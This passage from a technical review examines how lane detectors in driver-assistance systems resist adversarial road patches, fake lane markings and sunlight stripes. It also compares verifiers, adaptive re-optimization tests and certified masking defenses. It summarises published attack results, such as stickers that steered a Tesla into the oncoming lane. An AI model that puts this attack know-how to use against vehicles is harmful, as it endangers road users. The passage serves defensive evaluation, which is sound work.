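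AAM++ gained 4.23 points in the 2026 version, 0.47 more than AAM. Changing a single threshold moved its accuracy by up to 0.6 points, so the advantage over AAM could come from tuning. In the same test of settings, LaneATT's accuracy was around 89.7%, far above the undefended network's 78.85% on clean images. A gain of 4.23 points is too small to explain the difference, and the paper doesn't report what else differed.

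The test images also aren't fully independent, because they come from 94 simulated cases, each filmed for 50 to 300 consecutive frames. A few cases in which one method happens to do well can therefore shift the average. AAM's lead over the simpler methods is large enough to take seriously, but the differences among cutout, copy-paste, color shifts and MixUp are too small to rank them reliably.

The comparison gives no clean accuracy for the retrained detectors, so it doesn't show whether they got worse on ordinary roads. A separate experiment gives a hint. Zhang and colleagues took LaneATT networks trained on real roads and trained them further on LanEvil's clean simulator images. F1 rose by 9 to 15 points on the LanEvil test set and fell by 0.5 to 1.4 points on the original real datasets. That drop is small, but it came from adding simulator images without AAM.

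Nobody tested the retrained detectors in a moving car either. In the 2026 version, a small robot car with an undefended LaneATT network finished 32 of 40 runs on a model road without disturbances and 9 of 40 with them. Repeating those runs with AAM++ would have shown whether its 4-point gain in accuracy is enough to keep the car on the road.

### Random dirt and the worst pattern

LanEvil covers only natural disturbances, not attacks, and there are good reasons to doubt that the gains carry over to optimized patches.

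In a simplified model, a patch has 64 by 64 cells, each of which can be made slightly lighter or darker. Every cell has the same amount of influence on the detected line, but lightening a cell moves the line left for some cells and right for others, and the effects add up. An attacker who knows the network sets all 4,096 cells to push the line the same way. In a random pattern, about half the cells push each way and their effects almost cancel. The typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of cells, so it is 64 times smaller than the worst case. If the optimized pattern moves the line by 64 pixels, a random one typically moves it by about 1. The chance that a random pattern reaches even a tenth of the worst case is below one in a billion.

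Real dirt comes in blotches, which makes it more dangerous than fine noise. If the same patch consists of 64 stains, each 8 by 8 cells, and the cells within a stain all push the same way, a random pattern is only 8 times weaker than the worst one. About one pattern in 13,000 then reaches half the worst case. Training for 100 epochs on the 3,082 images that Bond and Lingg used would include about two dozen such patterns. Large random stains are therefore better training material than pixel noise, but patterns this strong are so rare that they hardly affect the average loss that training minimizes.

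The best argument that training on random dirt helps somewhat against adversarial patches is that it can make a network less sensitive to the road surface in general. If it halved the influence of every cell, it would also halve the worst case. But training stops pushing the network in this direction early. Cheng's repeated labels often differed by 10 pixels, so reducing a typical shift of 1 pixel would barely lower the training loss, even though an optimized pattern could still cause a shift of 64 pixels. Real networks are more complicated, and the effects of strong changes don't simply add up, but an attacker can exploit those complications too.

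An object detection experiment supports the pessimistic view. Lee and colleagues trained a second copy of their YOLOv5 detector with augmentation against common occlusions, including brightness changes, geometric distortions and areas replaced by random noise. They then optimized new patches against it. These patches hid 59.3% of objects, compared with 60.0% for the detector without this augmentation, and took about as long to make. Judging by recall, the augmented detector also missed 0.7 percentage points fewer objects on clean images, so the patches did the same additional damage to both detectors, and the small difference probably doesn't reflect resistance to patches. The augmentation also lowered a standard detection score on clean images from 0.658 to 0.603.

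In the same study, patches of random noise made the original detector miss 52.5% of objects. After training on the patch library, it missed only 17.8%, though it had barely improved against newly optimized patches. Memorizing the scenes may have lowered the miss rate, as with the library patches, but a test with only random noise would have suggested that the defense worked.

Testing on unfamiliar kinds of dirt doesn't solve this. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) trains a complete driving network on synthetic sensor faults, then tests it on stronger faults and on mask shapes it hasn't seen, such as ellipses. This test is stricter than most, but the paper warns that it doesn't establish robustness to unfamiliar conditions in general. The ellipses are new to the network, but they are placed at random, without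 a search for the ones that do the most damage.

No one seems to have published a test that trained a lane detector on synthetic dirt or occlusions and then optimized a road patch against that detector. The Graz study might count if its Gaussian noise was part of training, but the abstract is unclear about this.

AAM is the augmentation most likely to succeed in such a test, because it selects textures that have already misled the detector. But its collection is limited to textures in the dataset, and it stays the same unless someone rebuilds it as the weights change. An attacker can start from the most misleading strip in that collection and keep improving it.

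## Training on fake lane markings

Fake lane lines are harder to train against than optimized dirt patterns. A dirt pattern doesn't look like a lane line to a person, so retraining can in principle teach the detector to ignore it without changing how the detector responds to paint. A fake line is long, narrow and brighter than the asphalt around it, and thousands of labelled images have trained the detector to report such marks. Training it to ignore some of them conflicts with the rest of its training, so it may start to miss real lines too.

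Nobody seems to have published a test that trained a lane detector on fake lines and then attacked it with newly optimized ones. The closest experiment trained a small second network to check the detector's output and left the detector itself unchanged.

### Drawn lines, stickers and sunlight

The simplest attack in Sato and Chen's 2021 tests was a single line drawn on the road. A search program chose the line's start, end and width by trying many candidates, without access to the network's weights. The table compares this attack with their white-box patches over 40 runs per detector.

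| Detector design | Drawn line, chosen side | Drawn line, either side | White-box patch, chosen side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor-based | 90% | 95% | 78% |
| Row-wise classification | 83% | 93% | 75% |
| Pixel segmentation | 58% | 70% | 78% |
| Curve fitting | 30% | 48% | 48% |

The fake line has about five adjustable parameters, yet on two of the four designs it did at least as well as a patch optimized with gradients. Its lead of 8 to 12 points could be due to chance because there were so few runs. Even so, a detector trained to resist only dirt-like patches may be vulnerable to a simpler attack.

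Sato and Chen suspect that the anchor-based detector suffers from its preset straight lines and that the row-wise one relies too much on local detail. The segmentation network may also use the wider scene, such as whether the lines are roughly parallel. They tested only one network per design, so these explanations are guesses about the designs in general.

The curve-fitting detector's low figures are misleading because the search missed harmful lines. Lines optimized on the anchor-based detector succeeded against the curve-fitting detector in 90% of runs, counting either side, compared with 48% for lines optimized on the curve-fitting detector itself. A retrained detector could look robust for the same reason.

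Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, give the full account of Tencent's sticker attack on a Tesla Model S running 2018 software. They searched for the faintest marks that would still produce a strong line in the detector's output. At a crossroads, where the painted lines stop, the car followed such a mark into the oncoming lane, ending up 5.1 metres off course. Sato and Chen point out that lane centering generally isn't meant for intersections without lane lines, so the result is weak evidence about properly marked roads. Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behavior, stressed that drivers must pay attention, and mentioned no plan for a fix.

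Jing and colleagues blame the false detections on the detector's sensitivity. In the five camera images they used for the search, brightening a thin strip of ground by 7 to 28 steps on a 255-step scale was enough for the detector to report a line. Worn paint may also be only slightly brighter than the asphalt, so a detector retrained to ignore faint marks would probably miss some worn lines. The researchers recommend adding images with faint marks to the training data and rejecting lines that are unusually small or turn sharply, but they test neither idea.

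Such training could help even if it only stopped the faintest marks, because the attacker would then need wider or brighter ones, which a driver is more likely to notice. This argument is weaker for marks made of sunlight. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* describes an attack that creates bright stripes inside a shadow, about as wide as lane paint. People who watched driving videos failed to report the stripes in 80% of clear-day trials and 85% of wet-road trials. They also reported nothing unusual in 86% of clear-day trials without stripes, so the stripes hardly raised the number of reports.

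The paper attributes the result to shadow-removal software, which can treat bright areas inside a shadow as lane markings. However, its tests feed images directly to three lane detectors, so the stripes' resemblance to paint may explain the result just as well. The real-world crash also calls for some caution, because the car drove in a mock lane 1.6 metres wide, less than half the width of a highway lane, and ran OpenPilot 0.9.5, the last version before the network began to predict the desired curvature directly.

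Filters did little against the stripes. Noise and median blurring removed almost none of the false lines, while the most extreme JPEG compression removed 39 to 45% but visibly degraded the image. The paper explicitly leaves adversarial training with these stripes unexplored. Zhang and colleagues included sunlit strips between railings in their augmentation test, but no attacker had optimized the strips.

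### When a real and a fake line look the same

Imagine two roads that produce exactly the same camera image. On one road the line is real, and on the other somebody has added it. A single-image detector must return the same answer for both, so it gets one of them wrong. More training data, a larger network or a better attack algorithm can't change this. If the task is to decide whether a visible line is real, the error rate has a lower limit:

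error rate ≥ sum over x of min(P(x, real), P(x, fake))

P(x, real) is the probability that a randomly chosen case has the image x and a real line, and P(x, fake) is the corresponding probability for a fake line. If an image occurs 80 times with a real line and 20 times with a fake one, the best detector always reports the line and is wrong 20 times. A network that learns lane probabilities with the usual log loss would output 0.8 for this image, the share of its training cases that have a real line.

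A Dirty Road patch doesn't force this choice, because the image still contains enough information to identify the lane correctly. The true lines stay visible, and the stains are darker than paint.

Exact duplicates are rare, but different marks look alike at a distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a line 15 centimetres wide spans 15 pixels at 10 metres and fewer than 4 at 40 metres. Details that distinguish tape from paint near the car may be invisible farther ahead. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers the 30 metres between these distances in about 1.1 seconds, so the details may become visible only after the controller has started to steer.

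A training program could draw a fake stripe on the road with the correct perspective and the brightness of paint, keep the labels of the real lines, and leave the stripe unlabeled. An attack algorithm could choose the start, end and width that raise the loss most, which is a much smaller search than for a patch with thousands of cells. But where nothing in the image distinguishes the stripe from a real line, leaving it unlabeled only lowers the network's confidence in real paint. The program should exclude those pixels from the loss, as it should for hidden stretches of line.

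### Clues beyond the line itself

Road layout is the best clue within a single image. Real lane lines run roughly parallel to each other and to the road edge, so a line that cuts across the lane is suspicious. A detector can learn this from images in which the real lines are still visible, but at the Tesla's crossroads there were no real lines to compare with. In the simulated sunlight tests, one false stripe didn't cause a safety violation because the car followed the real line or the curb instead. Two parallel stripes did take it off course, and a simple check for parallel lines would accept them.

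The shadow study tested a Kalman filter, a tracker that predicts each line's position from previous frames and weighs new detections against the prediction. Depending on the detector, it blocked 58.5 to 68.0% of the false lines, considerably more than any image filter. But the researchers reused stripes that had already fooled the detectors and didn't optimize new ones against the tracker. A false line that separates gradually from the real one would stay close to the prediction in every frame. The tracker might also reject correct detections where a real lane splits or shifts.

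A detailed map gives the lane's width and curvature regardless of what is on the asphalt. Sato and Chen mention combining maps with laser scanners, as Waymo's self-driving cars do. A laser scanner supplies its own light, so it should distinguish a sunlit stripe from paint, but it can't detect that real paint is in the wrong place. Comparing the paint with the map can reveal this, unless roadworks have moved the lane since the map was last updated.

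A retrained single-image detector can use only a line's appearance and the road layout to tell fake lane markings from real ones. To use earlier frames or a map, developers have to change the network's inputs or add a check after it.

### Rejecting too many lines

Most of these clues are weak evidence, and how much they should count depends on how common fake lines are. In this invented example, a detected line is slightly too thin and a little crooked, and these features are 5 times as likely on a fake line as on a real one. Bayes' rule gives:

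odds that the line is fake = 5 × (share of fakes / share of real lines)

If 20% of the lines in the training data are fake, the odds that the line is fake are 5 × 0.2/0.8 = 1.25. It is more likely fake than real, so the detector learns to reject it. If only 0.1% of lines on real roads are fake, the odds are 5 × 0.001/0.999, or about 0.005. About 200 of every 201 such lines are then real, so the detector should keep them.

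To see the effect on errors, suppose that half of the fake lines and a tenth of the real ones have these features.

| Errors per 100,000 lines | 20% fakes | 0.1% fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every line | 20,000 | 100 |
| Reject lines with the features | 18,000 | 10,040 |

Rejection reduces errors by 10% on a test set with the same mix as the training data, but increases them a hundredfold on the road, almost entirely by removing real lines.

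The two kinds of error may not be equally harmful. If the detector briefly misses a real line, the system can often fill the gap using the other line or an earlier frame, whereas accepting a fake line may steer the car into oncoming traffic. In this example, rejection is worthwhile if accepting a fake does more than about 200 times as much harm as missing a real line. Training on 20% fakes with equal weights amounts to assuming a ratio of 250. That may be reasonable, but developers should choose the ratio deliberately rather than inherit it from the mix of their training data.

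They can still train the network on the many fakes it needs to learn the features, then correct the result. Dividing the network's odds by 250 turns 1.25 back into 0.005, but this correction works only if the network's probabilities are accurate to begin with. The correction also requires an estimate of how common fake lines are on real roads, and 0.1% is probably far too high.

### A separate lane verifier

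Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, leave the detector unchanged and train a second network to judge each line it reports. Their method works as follows:

1. Fit a smooth curve, a polynomial of degree 3, through the points of the detected line.
2. At each point on the curve, cut out a short row of pixels that crosses it.
3. Stack these rows into an image of 128 by 40 pixels, in which every lane line appears straight and upright.
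4. Classify this image as real or fake with a network of only three layers.

The real examples came from the labelled lines in TuSimple. A program generated the fake ones, which are curves that start on a real line near the car and drift away from it farther ahead. Because the program can generate any number of fakes from one real line, Xu and colleagues used focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well. They also trained the verifier adversarially and penalized missed fakes more heavily. The verifier has three layers, so adversarial training takes far less computing than it would on a full lane detector. The verifier added about 3 milliseconds per frame, lowering the speed from 29.8 to 27 frames per second.

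The generated fakes are curves over ordinary road images with no fake paint added, so the verifier mainly learns to check whether a reported line has paint under it. This suits attacks that make a detector report a line on bare asphalt. But the verifier would probably accept a drawn line, a sticker or a stripe of sunlight, because each would appear as a bright strip in the middle of the straightened image. Straightening also removes the line's direction and curvature, which might otherwise expose it. Xu and colleagues didn't test drawn lines.

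The tests covered small changes to the whole image, limited to 8/255, and two kinds of patch. One was a 100-by-100-pixel square. The other shrank with distance, like an object about 3 feet across lying on the road. The detector was LaneNet, a segmentation network with no defense of its own. In the adaptive tests, the attack also targeted the verifier.

| Attack | Fake lanes detected | Real lanes accepted |
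|---|---|---|
| Whole image, non-adaptive | 96.1% | 96.0% |
| Whole image, adaptive | 90.2% | 95.7% |
| Fixed-size patch, non-adaptive | 99.5% | 96.1% |
| Fixed-size patch, adaptive | 99.5% | 95.8% |
| Distance-scaled patch, non-adaptive | 98.3% | 94.7% |
| Distance-scaled patch, adaptive | 97.7% | 95.5% |

The abstract summarizes these results as detecting 96% of non-adaptive whole-image attacks, 90% of adaptive ones and 98% of patch attacks, while accepting at least 95% of true lanes. The patch figure holds for adaptive attacks. The acceptance figure is slightly overstated, because one row is just under 95%.

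The patch results are weaker than they look. Even without the verifier, the patches changed LaneNet's output only near the patches themselves, and the detected lanes barely overlapped with the intended ones. The overlap scores were 0.205 for the fixed patch and 0.082 for the distance-scaled one, where 1 is a perfect match. For these tests, Xu and colleagues gave the verifier the curve the attacker wanted instead of a curve fitted to what LaneNet had found. Much of that curve could run over untouched asphalt, which would make it easy to recognize as fake. A Dirty Road patch is much longer and could cover far more of the false line, so the 98% result is little evidence of how well the verifier would work against such patches.

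The whole-image attack is a harder test because it can alter every pixel the verifier receives. Without the verifier, it produced an overlap of 0.720 and removed all traces of the real lanes. But the adaptive version worked in two stages, and the second can undo part of the first. It first altered the image until LaneNet reported the false lane, then altered the straightened strip until the verifier accepted it, and copied those changes back into the image. Repeating both stages up to four times weakened the attack, reducing the share of fake lanes accepted from 9.8% to 4.4%.

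Xu and colleagues separated the stages because they couldn't pass gradients through the straightening step, and they suggest a differentiable attack as future work. If the curve stays fixed, straightening mostly copies pixels, so optimizing against both networks at once seems feasible and the 90% is probably optimistic.

The verifier can also reject too many real lines. Xu and colleagues set its threshold to reject 5% of the real lanes in a validation set. At 20 frames per second and two lines per frame, it would reject two real lines every second. Limiting false rejections to 1% would let through 49.6% of the fake lanes in the adaptive whole-image attack and 9.9% in the adaptive distance-scaled patch attack. If 0.1% of lines were fake, as in the invented example, a verifier with 98% detection and 5% false rejections would reject about 51 real lines for every fake one. Requiring several rejections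 in a row would reduce random errors, but a worn line rejected in one frame will probably look much the same in the next and be rejected again.

Removing a fake lane also doesn't recover the real one. After a successful whole-image attack, the car has no lines left to follow. The system can warn the driver, but Xu and colleagues leave open how the car should respond.

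## Attackers who re-optimize their patches against the hardened detector

Retraining changes a lane detector's weights, but an attacker can buy an updated car, extract the new weights and optimize a new patch against them. A hardened detector stops this attacker only if the new patch also fails. Many studies show only that the old patch fails, which is a much easier test.

### Four tests

Researchers can attack a hardened detector in four ways, listed here roughly from the easiest test to pass to the hardest.

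| Test | What the attacker does | What it means if the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Reuses patches optimized on the detector before hardening | Those particular patterns no longer work |
| Transfer | Optimizes patches on another network and tries them on the hardened detector | An attacker without the weights has a harder job |
| Re-optimization | Optimizes new patches on the hardened detector, within the limits used in training | The detector resists the kind of patch it trained on, as far as this attack can tell |
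| Changed limits | Does the same with a new patch size, place or style | The resistance extends to that change, as far as this attack can tell |

Testing a hardened detector only on old patches can overstate its robustness. An object detector that Lee and colleagues trained on patches missed 16% of objects with the old patches, but 59% after the same attack optimized new ones against it.

A transfer test is most informative when the patch is optimized against a second hardened detector, trained the same way from a different random start. An attacker who knows the training method but can't extract the weights could build such a detector.

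Passing the third test is weak evidence that a detector will pass the fourth. In the Dirty Road study, lengthening the patch from 12 to 36 metres raised the attack's success rate from 66% to 100%, so a detector that learned to resist short patches may still fail on long ones. The fourth test is also open-ended, because there is always another style of patch to try.

A careful test would go like this:

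1. Optimize patches on the original detector and confirm that they work. If they don't, later failures mean nothing.
2. Replay them on the hardened detector, and transfer patches from a second hardened copy.
3. Optimize new patches on the hardened detector itself, through every step up to the steering command, with at least as much computation as in step 1.
4. Repeat this with different goals, such as bending the lines left, bending them right and erasing them. Keep doubling the number of optimization steps until the success rate stops rising.
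5. Change the patch's length, width, position and permitted grays, one at a time.
6. Count a route as safe only if the car survives every attack on it.

Re-optimizing patches against the hardened detector takes a lot of computing, but much less than training the detector on patches of the same quality. Attacking 80 scenarios for 500 steps, with 20 frames per step, requires 800,000 gradient computations. At the speed of Bond and Lingg's standard training, that would take about 23 hours. The thousands of steps that Sato and colleagues used would take several days.

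### Gradients that mislead

Step 3 relies on gradients, and a hardened network can have useless gradients without being robust. Suppose a detector gives a lane pixel a score of 20, or a lane probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²⁰). This is about two billionths short of 1, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the log loss with respect to the score is the probability minus the label, or 1 − 1 = 0. PGD moves each patch cell by the sign of its gradient, so if all the lane pixels are like this, the patch never changes and the attack fails, even if some other pattern would erase the line.

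The usual name for this is gradient obfuscation. Adversarial training can cause it by accident, because useless gradients weaken the training attack and so lower the training loss, just as real robustness would. There are several warning signs:

- Patches from another network succeed more often than patches optimized on the hardened detector. A white-box attacker could simply have used the other network's patches, so the white-box search must have missed something.
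- One large gradient step does more damage than many small ones.
- Random patterns do as much damage as optimized ones.
- The attack still fails when it may recolor the whole road, lane lines included. No detector can find lines in uniform gray, so the fault lies with the attack.

The stop-sign tests in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* show two of these warning signs before any retraining. Random noise lowered the detector's mean average precision to 70% and a one-step attack lowered it to 73%, but Auto-PGD, a many-step attack that adjusts its own step size, left it at 95%. The paper calls this surprising and suggests that detecting a single class of object is too easy a task to reveal the attack's strength. The attacks may also have had different limits on how far they could change each pixel. In either case, the Auto-PGD result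 is not evidence that the detector is robust.

Street-scene segmentation provides the clearest case of misleading gradients. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Halmosi and Jelasity, 2023) reports attacks on one ordinary network and five adversarially trained ones, two of which came from earlier work that had claimed robustness. The attacks changed pixels across the whole image by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so these aren't patch results.

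A second attack, used alongside PGD, targets the features in the middle of the network. It searches for a change that turns the feature vector toward a random direction, which disrupts the information that later layers depend on. A combined version also raises the ordinary loss. The features can still provide a usable gradient when the output has saturated, as in the example with a score of 20.

The table gives the mean overlap between predicted and true areas, where 100 is perfect. For the last column, Halmosi and Jelasity took the lowest score that any attack achieved on each image and averaged these scores.

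| Training | Clean | 6 PGD steps | 120 PGD steps | Worst of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| DDC-AT, half of images attacked | 71.7 | 28.7 | 14.3 | 0.5 |
| PGD, half of images attacked | 69.0 | 25.8 | 14.7 | 0.7 |
| PGD, all images attacked | 42.5 | 19.0 | 11.3 | 10.1 |
| Combined attack, all images attacked | 54.9 | 18.4 | 11.0 | 9.6 |

The two networks from earlier work (DDC-AT and PGD on half of the images) look best in the table when the attack uses six PGD steps, but they are hardly better than the undefended network under the full set of attacks. The networks trained only on attacked images kept some robustness, but their clean scores fell by 20 to 32 points.

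Halmosi and Jelasity suspect that mixing clean and attacked images leads to gradient obfuscation, although they call this speculative and tested only a handful of networks. If they are right, this could affect patch training, where equal shares of clean and patched images are the obvious way to protect accuracy on ordinary roads. Lee and colleagues used that mix. Gittings and colleagues also trained on both kinds of image and re-optimized their test patches on the retrained network, but an attack on the network's features might find weaknesses that their patches missed.

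Bond and Lingg's lane detector withstood a fresh 20-step PGD attack with no clear loss of clean accuracy. That combination would also be more convincing if it held up under a longer attack and one aimed at the detector's features.

### From network output to steering

A test that measures only the network's output can overstate or understate a patch's effect on steering, because several steps lie between the two. In Blazevic and colleagues' simulator pipeline, the network gives each pixel a lane probability. The software samples this map at regular intervals, keeps the points above a threshold and projects them into a view from above. It then fits a second-degree curve to each lane line and measures how far the midpoint between the two curves, at the bottom of the image, lies from the image center. The steering controller uses only that offset.

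Small errors in the detected points can become larger errors in the line's estimated position near the car. Suppose a detector finds a line at 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 metres, and the software fits a second-degree curve to these points by least squares to estimate the line's position 4 metres ahead. An error of 10 centimetres in the nearest point shifts the estimate by 20 centimetres. If all five points are off by 10 centimetres, each in the direction that hurts most, the estimate shifts by 45 centimetres. The detector would look nearly unharmed if scored by its points, but this shift is larger than the 0.285 metres that counted as a successful attack on local roads. More points near the car would make the effect much smaller.

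Cleanup of the network's output can also help the attacker. In the whole-image attack by Xu and colleagues, the fake lane in the network's output only partly matched the attacker's target, but after the usual cleanup the two lines were almost identical.

The attack therefore has to optimize through these steps, some of which block gradients. A threshold outputs 0 or 1, so a tiny change in a probability usually doesn't change the output, and the gradient is zero. Attackers can replace the threshold with a steep but smooth curve when they compute the gradient, then use the real threshold when they test the patch. For the same reason, Sato and colleagues built a differentiable version of curve fitting into the Dirty Road attack. Sato and Chen note that a step of this kind is unavoidable for segmentation detectors.

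Blazevic and colleagues aimed their patches only at the probability map. Aiming at the final offset might have produced more swerves and fewer stops, which would matter when testing a hardened version of their networks.

### What lane-detector studies have tested

One defense against road patches changes how the car uses the detector's output without changing the detector's training. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) accounts for the uncertainty in the predictions, which the original OpenPilot controller did not use. In a driving simulator, the researchers placed Dirty Road patches 40, 80 and 120 metres ahead and let the attack alter 25% to 100% of each patch's pixels. The car drifted 0.8 to 1.2 metres with the original system and 0.1 to 0.4 metres with the modified one, a reduction of 55 to 91%.

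These are among the best results for any defense on OpenPilot, and the variation in position and area partly satisfies the fourth test. But if the patches targeted the original system, the evaluation only replayed them against the defended one. An attacker who knew about the defense could also optimize for low uncertainty, since the network computes its uncertainty from the same image.

The table shows how the main lane studies attacked their defenses.

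| Study | Defense | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues (2020) | Image filters | Road patches, apparently replayed |
| Cheng | Training with intervals | New one-step changes to the whole image |
| Bond and Lingg | Adversarial training | Whole-image changes re-optimized within the trained limit |
| Xu and colleagues | Separate lane verifier | Whole-image changes and patches re-optimized against detector and verifier in turn |
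| *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation* | Control that uses uncertainty | Road patches at several positions, re-optimization unclear |
| *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* | Input preprocessing | Sunlight stripes, apparently replayed |
| *Securing the Lane* | Noise, blur and adversarial training | Patches in a simulator, re-optimization unclear |

The table has no confirmed case of a road patch re-optimized against a lane detector trained on patches. *Securing the Lane* may include such a test, but its abstract doesn't confirm it, and it isn't clear whether anyone else has published one. The closest evidence therefore comes from other vision tasks.

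### Image classifiers and object detectors

The most encouraging result is for image classification. After finding that small-change training gave little protection against eyeglass frames and stickers, Wu and colleagues trained classifiers on optimized rectangles placed in the image. They report high robustness to newly computed eyeglasses and stickers, shapes not used in training. This suggests that patch training can pass the third and fourth tests. But a classifier chooses one label for the whole image and can use whatever the patch leaves visible, while a lane detector has to return exact positions for lines that may run through the patch.

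Training with a rectangle in a fixed place can leave a model vulnerable to patches elsewhere. According to Lee and colleagues, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) also optimize the patch's location and train image classifiers on the result. Lee and colleagues consider this impractical for object detection because there are too many possible placements. It may be easier for lane detection, where the patch has to lie on the road close to the car's path. A search over ten distances and five sideways positions would need only 50 trials per pattern.

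Results for object detectors are less encouraging. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares existing defenses, several of which find the patch and remove it before detection. Most failed against attacks designed with full knowledge of the defense. SAC, which uses a network to find the patch's outline, was easy to bypass. PAD held up much better, which the study attributes to its use of properties that all patches share. An attacker can avoid PAD only by suppressing those properties, which also weakens the patch.

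A lane detector could benefit from the same principle if an effective road patch must have some visible property that ordinary asphalt lacks. The Dirty Road rules make this unlikely because they are designed to make the patch look like dirt. The study also finds that defenses with random or complicated parts hold up relatively well. This result may overstate their robustness, because randomness makes gradients noisy, and an attacker may only need to average the gradients over more runs.

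The 2025 OpenPilot study is closer to lane detection in that it retrained the network that finds OpenPilot's lane lines, but it attacked a different output, the distance to the car ahead, with patterns placed over that car. For each of four attacks, the researchers retrained one copy of the network on 9,600 attacked frames, then tested it on images from the other three attacks. They trained a fifth copy on a mix of all four.

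Within 20 metres, Auto-PGD caused an average error of 34.45 metres before mixed training and 5.84 metres after it, which the paper presents as a success. But the network trained only on random noise did almost as well, with an error of 7.43 metres, while the network trained on one-step attacks had an error of 16.83 metres. Random noise contains no information about the network's weaknesses, so it is hard to believe that training on it makes a network more robust than training on a gradient attack does.

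The study appears to have created its attacked images once, on the original network, and reused them for every retrained copy. That would be a simpler explanation for the result, because any retraining that changes the weights enough would make the old patterns fail. The only way to find out whether the retrained copies resist new attacks is to run Auto-PGD again on each one.

Mixed training also seemed to make the network much less accurate at long range. With random noise, the average error between 60 and 80 metres went from 0.14 metres to −43.04 metres, meaning the network greatly underestimated the distance to the car ahead. The paper attributes this to training that favored short distances. But under the other three attacks, the same network's error at that range was less than 1.5 metres, so the figure may be a misprint or an artifact of the noisy images.

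### Patches in an unfamiliar style

Training on one style of attack can make a network worse at handling others. In the same study, a stop-sign detector trained on sticker-like patterns scored 41% under the one-step attack, compared with 73% for the detector without adversarial training. Its score with random noise also fell, from 70% to 55%. Outdated attack images should do less damage, so they could explain a gain in robustness but not this loss. A lane detector trained only on dirty-looking patches could similarly become more sensitive to shadows or fake lines.

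Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured the effect of unfamiliar patterns on a simpler task, deciding whether a photograph contains a patch. They used ten ready-made patches that had been optimized on image classifiers. They trained each detection model on clean photographs and photographs with one of the patches, then tested it separately on that patch and on the other nine. A simple classifier using features from a vision transformer, a common type of image network, was right about 97% of the time for the familiar patch and 80% for unfamiliar ones. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time if clean and patched photographs were equally common.

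None of these patches targeted the detection model, so the 80% applies to new patterns from an attacker who doesn't know about the defense. A patch optimized to avoid detection would probably do more damage.

The paper also concludes that adding random noise during training doesn't help with unseen patches, and reports that accuracy fell from 85.26% to 79.81%. This would bear on the Graz finding that noise protects lane detectors, but the evidence is weak. The model trained without noise scored 85% on unseen patches and 80% on unseen patches in noisy photographs. These scores are so close to the reported figures that the drop may come entirely from noise in the test photographs, not from noise in training.

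A better reason to be careful with noise is that ten standard image classifiers became easier to fool when Kumar and Agarwal added it to patched photographs. For ResNet-18, a small image network, the patches' success rate rose from 46% to 78%. If lane detectors behave the same way, adding noise to the camera image while driving could make a patch more effective. However, classifiers trained with noise might react differently, and these patches weren't on a road.

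One way to prepare for unknown patch styles is to train on patches from many attack methods. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collects such patches in advance and extracts what they have in common, so training doesn't require generating new ones. Its system also moves the camera to get a better view of a suspicious object, and the paper reports a 95% reduction in attack success across several tasks, including object detection for driving. A car following its lane can't circle a patch to get a better view. It sees the patch from many distances as it approaches, but an attacker can plan for those views because the car's path is predictable.

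### Guarantees for any patch of a given size

A certified defense guarantees that no patch up to a stated size can change the output on a given image, which removes the need to search for ever stronger attacks. Most research on certified defenses concerns image classification.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) combines a special form of augmentation with PatchCleanser, an existing certified defense that blacks out parts of the image. The defense uses 36 overlapping square masks, arranged so that at least one completely covers any patch of the permitted size. For a patch p pixels wide and masks s pixels apart, each mask must be p + s − 1 pixels wide. With p = 20 and s = 19, the masks are 38 pixels wide on a 128 by 128 pixel image.

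The classifier first labels the image 36 times, with a different mask each time:

1. If all 36 labels agree, the defense returns that label.
2. If some labels differ from the majority, it takes each mask behind a minority label and adds every possible second mask. If the label stays the same throughout, the defense returns it.
3. If no minority label passes this check, it returns the majority label.

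An image is certified if the classifier gives the correct label for all 666 combinations of one or two masks on the clean image. If an attacker then adds a patch to a certified image, one of the masks covers the patch completely. Every combination that includes that mask looks exactly as it would without the patch, so the classifier labels it correctly.

If all 36 labels agree, they match M's label, which is correct. If the majority label is correct, no wrong minority label can pass the check, because adding M as the second mask restores the correct label. If the majority label is wrong, M is in the minority and passes the check. The defense therefore returns the correct label in every case. The proof doesn't rely on gradients or on any particular attack, so knowing the weights doesn't help the attacker.

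The masks also hide the sign. In a small network, masks near the border caused an error rate of about 3%, but the four masks over the center caused 50 to 59%, because speed-limit signs look the same without their digits. Saxena and colleagues therefore trained their networks using Cutout with the defense's own masks, placing two random masks on each image and half the time choosing one of them from the central area.

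The table gives results for a ResNet-50 network on 2,000 German traffic signs, for patches that cover 2.4% of the image.

| | Ordinary training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, no defense | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Clean accuracy, with defense | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Certified accuracy | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy under optimized patches, with defense | 74.6% | 85.7% |

The paper reports a loss of 2.4 points of clean accuracy, but this compares two networks that both use the defense. Compared with an ordinary network and no defense, the loss is 5.5 points. The 85.7% accuracy was measured against patches that targeted the undefended network, so it isn't a worst case. Accuracy against the worst possible patches on these images lies between 60.0 and 85.7%. Each network was trained only once, so luck could account for some of the improvement, but hardly for 55 points.

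### What a lane guarantee would require

The masking argument also works for lane detection, even though its outputs are numbers rather than labels that can match exactly. If the detector outputs the position of the lane center at a fixed distance, a clean image is certified when that output stays within Δ of the true position under every combination of one or two masks. During driving, the system looks for a first mask for which the outputs across all possible second masks differ by at most 2Δ, and it returns the midpoint between the highest and lowest.

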